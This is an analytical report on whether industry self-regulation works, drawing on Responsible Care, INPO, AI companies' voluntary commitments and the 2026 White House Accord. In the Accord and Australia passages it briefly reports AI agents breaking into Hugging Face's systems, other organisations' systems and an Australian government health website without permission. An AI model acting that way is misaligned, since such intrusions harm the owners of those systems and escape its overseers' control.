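Researchers can tell whether signing a code of practice changes a company's behaviour only by measuring members and non-members in the same way, which is seldom possible. The American chemical industry is the best-studied exception. Since 1987 its larger plants have had to report their toxic emissions to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whether or not their owners belong to Responsible Care, the industry's own programme.

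### Pollution under Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership.

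The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but no limits on emissions. The pollution code required members to keep reducing waste but set no minimum reduction, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices, as King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the codes.

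King and Lenox studied the emissions of 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in its branch of the industry.

Members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and after 1990 non-members improved faster than before while members continued at about the same pace. A second method, which accounted for lasting differences between companies, found no significant difference between the two groups. But that method relies only on companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of them. The study included 130 members of the association in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The results are therefore better evidence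 that the programme failed to help than that it did harm.

Even that conclusion calls for caution, for two reasons. First, the researchers had no direct figures for output, so they relied on numbers of employees and on a production ratio that plants reported carelessly. A plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Second, the programme may also have improved the behaviour of non-members, in which case comparing them with members would understate its benefit. Under its codes, members were supposed to check on their suppliers and customers, and campaigners may have turned their attention to companies outside the programme.

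### Joining for cover

A self-regulatory programme can attract the companies with the most to hide, because membership makes them look like other companies. Economists call this adverse selection, as distinct from moral hazard, in which a company relaxes after joining because membership protects it from criticism. Either could leave a programme with many polluters, but only moral hazard would mean the programme caused some of the pollution.

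King and Lenox found that companies that were members in 1990 emitted more than similar non-members. The members were also larger, more dependent on chemicals and better known. The researchers measured how well known companies were by asking business students which ones they recognised. This pattern fits adverse selection, but many of these companies already belonged to the association, and Responsible Care came with their membership. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join later.

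Suppose a member's plant emits 100 tonnes a year and a similar non-member's plant emits 60. Membership might have added 40 tonnes, or the member's plant might always have emitted 100. Comparing how fast each plant improves is better, but that rate can also differ for reasons unrelated to membership. A dirty plant may improve slowly because its old equipment is expensive to clean up, or quickly because it has cheap improvements left to make.

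Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for companies that had joined Responsible Care for reasons unrelated to the plant being measured. For example, if a company like Dow, which has plants in several states, has to clean up a plant in New Jersey because of local pressure, joining costs it less, so it is more likely to join. Its Louisiana plant then comes under the program for a reason unrelated to Louisiana. Economists call such a reason an instrumental variable, and it lets them estimate the effect of membership itself on the Louisiana plant.

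A study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution across all the plants fell by about 4 per cent a year, so the estimated increase was equivalent to nearly four years of reductions.

The exact figure is less certain than it looks. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger that covered 2,735 plants, found no average effect in most versions of the analysis and a 7 to 9 per cent increase in pollution in a few. The method also assumes that pressure on Dow in New Jersey affects pollution at its Louisiana plants only by making Dow more likely to join. If Dow instead responded by moving its dirtiest work to Louisiana, the estimate would wrongly count the added pollution there as an effect of the programme. The two economists checked whether their different instruments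 gave consistent answers, but several instruments can be wrong in the same direction. Still, none of these analyses, which used different data and different ways of allowing for who joined, found that the programme reduced pollution at the average member's plant.

### Fewer accidents

The same two economists got a very different result for safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. They estimated a larger reduction, 5.75 per 100 plants, for accidents that involved process safety or breaches of the codes. The two estimates are hard to reconcile because these accidents are a subset of the total.

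A simpler method, which matched members' plants with non-members' plants that seemed about equally likely to join, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Matching cannot adjust for differences missing from the data, such as how careful a plant's manager is. The larger estimate assumes that pressure from pollution regulators affects accidents only by making companies join, but equipment installed to satisfy a regulator might also prevent leaks. The true effect is uncertain, but even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

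A single programme could plausibly reduce accidents without reducing pollution. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and kills its workers, so managers have good reason to copy whatever prevents explosions elsewhere. Routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Responsible Care held many workshops where members could learn from each other, and this may be enough when each company wants to improve anyway. Pollution control is more like a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm gains by skipping it.

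The benefit may not have lasted. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found no significant reduction in accidents from membership between 1995 and 2010. They suggest that the programme helped mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

### What outside certification added

Campaigners noticed early that nobody was checking the members. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme's rules required them to make public. Of the 58 per cent that responded, 17 per cent answered all nine questions, or about one in ten of the plants called. The association introduced visits by industry peers in 1996. When the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information.

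In June 2002 the association approved certification by independent third parties. That October, in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), its spokesman Yosie responded to Lenox's findings by saying that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system. He added that a UN summit in Johannesburg had recognised Responsible Care as one of the world's leading initiatives of its kind. Certification became compulsory in 2005, and members had to renew it every three years.

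Critics had asked for independent checks, and certification gave researchers a good opportunity to test whether such checks work. The researchers compared the change in accident rates at members' plants with the change at other plants over the same period. For example, if accidents fell from five to four per 100 plants among members and from four to three among non-members, the researchers would not credit certification, because both groups improved by the same amount.

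Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no detectable average effect on emissions. An unpublished 2013 version had reported a reduction. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Accidents are rare enough that a modest improvement could have gone undetected, so these results do not prove that certification did nothing. But they are disappointing, because certification was supposed to fix the programme's main weakness.

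The most likely explanation is that the certifiers checked management practices, such as whether a company set goals and reviewed its progress. A company can have an excellent procedure for setting goals and still set easy ones. The compulsory audits of offshore drilling companies had a similar limitation.

The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that members had cut their sulphur oxide emissions by 45 per cent since 2017. Their emissions of hazardous air pollutants rose by 2 per cent, while the number of plants reporting them rose by 14 per cent. Nearly 1,200 plants undergo third-party audits. Without figures for non-members over the same period, nobody can tell how much of the change in emissions is due to Responsible Care.

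### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American operators set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, inspects its members much more closely. A chemical company could satisfy Responsible Care by sending in a form about itself. INPO sends teams of industry peers to each plant about every two years to watch people work, including in the control room, and rate the plant.

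The ratings are confidential, but INPO shows them to the chief executives plant managers answer to. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session each year at which the executives see every plant ranked from best to worst. An executive at the bottom of the list has to face colleagues whose businesses might not survive another serious accident. This is why Rees called his 1994 book about the industry *Hostages of Each Other*.

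A low rating also costs money because the operators' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. The insurer requires its members to belong to INPO. Because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can also close a plant, INPO rarely has to threaten operators. By 2000, according to King and Lenox, INPO had twice chosen to show the commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

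Rees considered INPO a surprising success, and credited a shared "industrial morality" as well as outside pressure. The plants did run better. American reactors produced 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and 88 per cent in 2000, according to the US Energy Information Administration, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. Output mainly measures reliability, but plants that often break down are usually less safe too.

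No American commercial reactor has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. About 100 reactors have run for 45 years, a total of roughly 4,500 reactor-years. If each reactor had a one in 4,500 chance of a meltdown every year, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of seeing none in that time. At one in 1,000, the chance would be about 1 per cent. The annual risk was therefore probably well below one in 1,000, but this record is not enough to determine how much INPO reduced it.

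INPO's effect is hard to isolate because every operator joined, leaving no control group. The commission tightened its own rules after the accident, and operators gained experience and closed some of their worst plants. In the late 1990s several states opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners a new reason to keep reactors running. Any of these changes could explain part of the improvement.

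The industry was also unusual. King and Lenox note that it had fewer companies than the chemical industry and that government regulation limited competition between them. A utility with a local monopoly could share its best safety methods without losing customers. Frontier AI also has few developers, but they compete intensely.

INPO works closely with its regulator, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The two organisations jointly prepared the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), an official account of American nuclear safety for other governments to review. Outsiders trying to judge INPO therefore can't treat the commission as a detached critic.

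### When plants keep their promises

Chemical companies had a regulator too, and the EPA could fine them for breaking the law, so having a regulator is evidently not enough. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) investigated what else matters, using data from 1993 to 2003 on a sample of American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act. They examined which of the plants that had formally committed to police themselves then improved their compliance practices and results.

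Plants were more likely to keep their promises if regulators were closely watching them and their competitors, and less likely if they had made the promises under an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a history of breaking the law, where the public most needed self-regulation to work, were also significantly less likely to keep their promises.

The finding about threats complicates the model of the brokers' organisation, in which a credible threat is enough. A plant that promises to reform under threat from an official may only want the official to leave, while one that volunteers may intend to keep its promise. Frequent inspections make an empty promise riskier for both.

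Plants chose whether to make a promise, which weakens this evidence. Those that volunteered without any threat may have been better run to begin with, which would make unforced promises look more effective than they are. The study is also about individual plants obeying the law, and an industry association that asks its members to exceed the law may find it harder to get results.

### AI companies and their promises to the White House

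In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies followed by July 2024. The commitments, which nobody was assigned to check, included testing their most powerful models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting their model weights from theft and publishing what their models could and couldn't do.

Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 76 per cent of the answers. The whole team discussed the rest.

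The average company scored about 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. These scores may be too low, because a company might have good reasons to keep its security methods secret, and most of the commitments did not require it to publish anything. Other scores are generous, because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or pictures and so passed automatically on questions about watermarking that output.

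The six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time took the top six places:

| Company | Forum member | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Founder | 83% |
| Anthropic | Founder | 80% |
| Google | Founder | 77% |
| Microsoft | Founder | 73% |
| Amazon | From May 2024 | 67% |
| Meta | From May 2024 | 67% |
| Ten other companies | No | About 40% on average |

A gap of about 34 percentage points is large, but it is weak evidence of what the Forum achieved. Part of the gap is circular, because one of the 30 questions asked whether a company belonged to a body that shares information about risks, and companies earned that point largely by being in the Forum. Leaving the question out would narrow the gap by only one or two percentage points.

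Differences between the companies matter much more. The commitments suited developers of leading models better than firms such as Palantir or Salesforce, which mostly build on other companies' models and may have few weights of their own to protect. Large developers also have more staff to write the reports that earn points. All six members had signed in the first round, in July 2023, before the Forum had done any work. The only other company to sign then was Inflection, which scored 37 per cent. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, so it is a poor example of what a leading developer does without the Forum.

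Selection probably has the opposite effect here from the one it had in the chemical industry. Responsible Care's members began with higher emissions than their peers, which could make the programme look worse than it was. The Forum's founders were probably already testing their models and publishing the results, which makes the Forum look better. It may still have helped, since it has published technical reports partly to help companies keep commitments like these. A better test would be to score Amazon and Meta just before they joined and again a year later, alongside similar companies that stayed out.

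Wang and colleagues found that vague wording made some promises, such as "protecting children", almost impossible to judge. Meta received the point for working with child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents some child abuse from being detected. The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what counts as success and which kinds of company they cover, and that companies report publicly on what they have done, perhaps six months after signing.

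### Features that go with success

| Programme | Who checks | What a bad result costs | Measured outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2005 | The company, with peer visits from 1996 | Embarrassment | Pollution no better and possibly worse, fewer accidents at first |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside certifiers | Certification, which members need | No detectable further improvement |
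| INPO | INPO staff and other operators | Shame among peers, higher premiums, possible closure | Much better plant performance, with no control group |
| White House commitments | Nobody | Bad publicity | About 53 per cent, with no comparison to earlier conduct |

In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King later listed features that effective programmes tend to share. Members face pressure from campaigners or a possible law, somebody judges compliance clearly and impartially, third parties often do the checking, and members have a forum in which to revise the rules. INPO has most of these features, although its inspectors come from the industry. Responsible Care hired outside inspectors and saw no measurable gain, so inspectors' independence seems to matter less than what they check and what happens after a bad report.

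However, INPO had several advantages at once, and one successful industry is not enough to tell which of them was essential. Its inspectors watch actual operations, its ratings affect insurance premiums, and its members share the damage from any accident. A new body that copied only the peer inspections might cost as much as INPO without achieving the same results.

The difference between accidents and pollution in the chemical industry may be the most useful finding for AI developers. A developer whose model weights are stolen loses a valuable asset, so it has reason to adopt a good security practice learned from a competitor. It has less reason to pay for a safeguard that protects strangers from its customers, so a forum without penalties is less likely to get its members to adopt one.

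## Whether self-regulation heads off legislation

Responsible Care did not measurably reduce its members' pollution, but it could still have been worth the expense to the chemical industry if it dissuaded legislators from regulating the industry. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how voluntary measures can have this effect and who gains from it.

### Just enough to keep campaigners at home

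In one model of self-regulation, the people who would benefit from a law campaign for it only if they value the law more than the money and time the campaign would take. Companies can wait for the campaign, or they can improve their conduct until a law would add too little to be worth campaigning for.

Suppose some factories emit ten tonnes of a toxic chemical a year, and each tonne removed is worth $10 million to nearby residents. The first tonne costs the factories $1 million to remove, the second $2 million, and so on up to $10 million for the tenth. A law would make them remove all ten. The residents could guarantee that law by spending $40 million on a campaign.

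If the factories do nothing, the residents will campaign, because a campaign would cost them $40 million and win a law worth $100 million to them. But if the factories remove six tonnes voluntarily, a law would remove only the other four. Removing those is worth $40 million to the residents, no more than the campaign would cost, so they don't campaign.

| | No threat of a law | Campaign and law | Voluntary cut |
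|---|---|---|---|
| Tonnes removed | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Benefit to residents | 0 | $100 million | $60 million |
| Cost of the campaign | 0 | $40 million | 0 |
| Cost to the factories | 0 | $55 million | $21 million |
| Net gain to everyone | 0 | $5 million | $39 million |

The residents end up with $60 million either way, and the factories save $34 million. Maxwell and colleagues point out that companies here deter their opponents by making them better off, whereas a company usually deters a rival by making entry look unprofitable.

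The more it costs to campaign for a law, the less the factories need to cut voluntarily. If a campaign cost $70 million, they would need to remove only three tonnes, and above $100 million they would not need to remove any. Lobbying against a law makes it more expensive to win, so a company has reason to lobby and regulate itself at the same time.

The public can still lose from the bargain. Suppose people in a town downwind also value each tonne cut at $10 million but are too scattered to organise. They would gain $100 million from the law without paying for the campaign, but only $60 million from the voluntary cut. The public as a whole would gain $120 million from the voluntary cut, compared with $160 million from the law after campaign costs. Even counting the factories' savings, the voluntary cut leaves society $6 million worse off than the law would.

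The residents lose if legislators would have acted without a campaign, as they sometimes do after a disaster. They also lose if they can't tell what the factories have done. If the factories announce a cut of six tonnes but remove only two, the residents get $20 million and have to start campaigning when they find out. In Egorov and Harstad's model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays.

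### Toxic emissions and conservation groups

Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on American emissions of 17 toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, because people who already belong to a group are easier to organise. Companies reduced their emissions more where the threat was greater, as the theory predicts.

But people who join conservation groups may also complain to the local plant or elect officials who inspect it more often, so companies might clean up without thinking about future laws. The result also supports only half of the theory. It suggests that companies respond to the threat of a law, but not that their response keeps any law from passing.

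Innes and Sam (2008) found a more immediate reward for companies that volunteered. They studied 33/50, a programme in which more than 1,200 companies promised the Environmental Protection Agency that they would cut emissions of 17 toxic chemicals by more than the law required. Regulators scrutinised participants less closely, and expecting this encouraged companies to join. Companies were also more likely to join in states with more environmentalists. The programme did reduce pollution.

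### How voluntary action changes opinions

The other half of the theory is that voluntary action makes people less eager for a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this in experiments on six environmental issues, including bluefin tuna, wind turbines and plastic packaging.

On packaging, for example, they first asked whether the government should ban plastic containers for food and drink. They then asked people to suppose that companies had voluntarily started using recycled plastic, and repeated the question. They randomly varied whether all or half of the companies took part, and whether the containers had 70 or 30 per cent recycled content. They converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 100, with 100 meaning the strongest support for a law.

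The table shows the change in support, in points, among activists and officials. Each person considered three issues, and each range covers the separate estimates for the first, second and third.

| Group | All companies, demanding steps | All companies, modest steps | Half of companies, either kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,374 supporters of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group | −20 to −21 | −13 to −16 | −1 to −3 |
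| 1,722 people who had signed a climate petition | −17 to −19 | −10 to −13 | −1 to +1 |
| 923 government officials | −11 to −12 | −7 to −10 | −2 to +1 |

Support for a law also fell substantially among 1,708 members of the public. It fell more when every company took part, but respondents did not distinguish between demanding and modest steps.

In a second experiment, with 608 officials, Malhotra and colleagues varied the share of companies taking part. Support for a law fell by 4 or 5 points when three-quarters of the companies volunteered, by 7 to 11 when 95 per cent did, and by 12 to 16 when all of them did. Officials evidently see more need for a law when even a few companies hold out.

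People who change their minds in this way aren't necessarily making a mistake. If every food company already used 70 per cent recycled plastic, a ban on plastic would achieve less, and the residents in the factory example stay at home for the same reason. The public's indifference to how much the companies did is more worrying. If the residents judged the factories only by how many took part, a cut of three tonnes might satisfy them as well as a cut of six. The activists' responses did vary with how much the companies did, by 4 to 8 points.

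Malhotra (2019) reports simulations of how these changes in opinion might affect policy. Without voluntary action, supporters of strict regulation prevailed in 68 per cent of cases. This fell to 16 per cent when all companies took modest steps and to 4 per cent when all took demanding ones. He concluded that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective".

The effects would probably be smaller in a real political fight. The researchers told people to assume that the companies had acted, and no campaigner argued that 30 per cent recycled plastic wasn't much. Only about 9 per cent of the officials invited to the first experiment completed it. Three-quarters of those who did worked in local government and might know little about how Congress would react.

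These experiments didn't cover AI, where the demand for government control is fairly strong. In an experiment in seven countries, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people on average preferred government to private authority over AI. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, while Indians and South Africans had no significant preference. Repeating the packaging experiment with a real AI agreement would show whether the companies' promises weaken that demand.

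### Voluntary promises from 2023 to 2026

The commitments that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 did not prevent binding rules for long. That October, President Joe Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Voluntary promises may matter more for what a law contains than for whether it passes, because a list of what companies already do is a convenient starting point for an official drafting a rule. Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies influencing which subjects policymakers considered, and 13 described ordinary advocacy.

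OpenAI used the 2023 commitments in roughly this way when its proposal, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, presented them as one of the existing "building blocks" of a national safety framework. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that the company published the proposal on 2 June 2026, the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. A company might make this argument if it wanted a law close to its existing practice, but would be unlikely to do so if it wanted no law at all.

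The Trump administration also preferred voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government early access to frontier models. Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, describes the order as a retreat from a draft with a much longer review period. In August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to settle how the government would treat new models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the resulting rulebook was private and that smaller AI laboratories were unhappy about it.

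### The White House Accord

By September the companies had more to explain. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission. On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI on the same day.)

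Jensen Huang signed the accord for the chipmaker Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic and Sundar Pichai for Google. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

In a one-page text, the companies promised four layers of controls and audits, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. CNA reported that the White House announced dates for the controls and audits on 3 December, after members of its AI task force met the companies.

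| Layer | What each company promised | Date set on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
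| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and see that the company fixes problems | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

In the Accord, the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. But each company chooses its own auditor and decides how strict its controls should be, and the Accord does not require the companies to publish the audits.

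Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, as the law firm Baker Botts points out in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A company that misses a deadline therefore faces bad publicity and perhaps the president's displeasure. A company that falsely told customers it had passed an audit might be in more serious trouble, because the Federal Trade Commission, which is already investigating several AI companies, can act against deceptive claims under existing law.

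The signatories and the administration seemed to disagree about what the Accord was for. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The Accord says it may make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time".

Malhotra and colleagues' results suggest that a company that did want to use such an agreement to avoid a law would do better to recruit Microsoft and Amazon than to ask for tougher audits, because officials and the public responded more to the number of companies than to what they promised. An agreement among all the large developers to do very little could be more politically useful than a demanding one that half of them refused to sign.

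### What the signatories lobbied about

Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia each spent more on federal lobbying between July and September 2026 than in any earlier quarter. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* report the amounts and subjects from the companies' filings.

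| Company | Spending, July to September 2026 | Subjects included |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $2.15 million | Export controls, competition policy, responsible AI design, 6G networks |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | Export controls, children's online safety, the electricity costs of data centres, the order renaming AI |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | Cybersecurity tests for frontier models, safety oversight, copyright, antitrust protection for sharing information |

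The amounts are not exactly comparable, because Nvidia used the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two used the lobbying law's. The filings also list the subjects a company lobbied on, but not always which side it took. For example, Anthropic has publicly supported tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, has opposed them.

Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Meta still spent far more, with $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). But Meta had already spent $5.8 million in the same quarter of 2025, and it lobbies on much besides AI. Google spent $3.6 million and Microsoft $2 million in the 2025 quarter, according to Axios' *Meta tops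 spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

Lobbying is only part of what companies and their executives spend on politics. Brockman, who signed the Accord for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's political action committee, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. That is more than twice what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026.

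On 30 November, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI repeated their calls for tighter rules on advanced AI, Grande (2026) reported, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that could block a model's release. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore oversimplified when he told reporters that all the money was on the side of having no regulation. Still, a company can sincerely want a federal law and also want it to replace stricter state ones.

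### The fight over federal preemption

Federal preemption has been the main legislative fight over AI since 2025. The campaign group Tech Oversight accuses Google, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, among others, of pushing for a blanket ban on state AI laws. It does not name Anthropic. The group is a determined opponent of these companies, so the accusation needs support from the companies' own statements or documents. The attempts themselves are a matter of public record:

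- In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- In December 2025, after Republicans in Congress had tried again, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.
- In June 2026 two House members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, circulated a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years.
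- In July 2026 they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.
- On 19 November 2026 Trahan published a summary of a revised version, under which state laws more protective than the federal one would survive.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association, also argues for one national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that its president, Matt Schruers, said at a panel on 1 December that inconsistent state rules could be especially expensive for smaller businesses. Boiler makers had a similar complaint a century earlier, but they wanted every state to enforce a demanding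 code. The ten-year moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal duties, which would have meant relying more on developers' voluntary promises.

Opponents of state laws have also attacked them directly. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that a frontier AI bill was "unfixable". The bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A Utah House committee had approved it without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

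Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued over it but before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center as saying that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements". There is no sign in either state that voluntary safety measures made the difference, and a threatening letter or a lawsuit can stop a law more directly than such measures can.

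### Laws that came anyway

The commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 did not prevent state legislation. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier AI, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the CCIA had asked for a veto.

The companies' own safety frameworks may have made California's law easier to pass, but they may also explain why the law lets each company decide so much of what its framework contains.

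Australia's government went further on 10 November 2026, six weeks after the Accord. It announced that it would legislate compulsory protections for every frontier AI company that wants to operate there. OpenAI's agents had infiltrated an Australian government health website, and the government thought the company's disclosure inadequate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties:

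- maintain security controls throughout a model's development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of its models
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes

The controls and outside evaluations resemble what the companies promised Trump. The Accord's four layers do not include the incident reports, the published frameworks or the "significant penalties" that a new Australian regulator would enforce. However, the Australian plan had no draft law or starting date. The government had not decided which companies would count as frontier developers, how independent evaluation would work or how large the penalties would be. The developers therefore still had time to lobby for a milder version.

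American voters did not seem satisfied with self-regulation either. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll in November 2026 said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their vote, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The question combined the two subjects, so some may have cared more about electricity bills than about dangerous models. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and several of their incoming committee chairs promised to investigate AI companies.

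### Telling forestalling from deadlock

Congress often fails to pass laws for reasons unrelated to self-regulation. Suppose it had a 10 per cent chance of passing a law on frontier AI within two years, and the Accord halved that to 5 per cent. Two years without a law would be almost no evidence of the Accord's effect, because the chance of that outcome would be 95 per cent with the Accord and 90 per cent without it. If the chance of a law had instead fallen from 68 to 16 per cent, as in Malhotra's simulation, the absence of a law would be real evidence, because its probability would be 84 per cent with the Accord and only 32 per cent without it.

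A bill that had enough votes and lost them after the companies made their promise would be more persuasive evidence, especially if legislators gave the promise as their reason. The American Petroleum Institute's case comes close, because in 1991 it persuaded its regulator to wait for a voluntary standard. Company documents recommending a voluntary measure as a way to stop a bill would also help, much as the executive's letter did in the Hydrolevel case.

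Comparisons can help where no such record exists. The developers' promises apply equally in Illinois and Utah, so they cannot by themselves explain why Illinois passed a law and Utah did not. The White House's letter is a better explanation. One could also compare bills on frontier safety with bills on AI subjects that companies have made no promises about. If both kinds stall equally often, the promises are probably not the cause.

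The federal record up to early December 2026 suggests that deadlock, more than self-regulation, kept Congress from legislating. Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI before the Accord, and Trump had resisted calls for one. The Accord may have been his substitute for a law he did not want anyway. Since then, the leading House bill has become more favorable to strict state laws, although the election could account for that.

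The companies' deadlines fall just before and just after the new Congress meets in January 2027. The Accord will have forestalled a law if members who had supported compulsory audits stop doing so because the companies have hired their own auditors. If an audit bill instead fails because Congress and the president cannot agree on preemption, the cause will be deadlock, even if lobbyists often cite the Accord.

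## What the Frontier Model Forum has produced

The six companies that signed the White House Accord promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Four of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, already belonged to the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), which had the same purpose. The FMF had been publishing for nearly three years by then, so its record is some evidence of what frontier developers produce together voluntarily.

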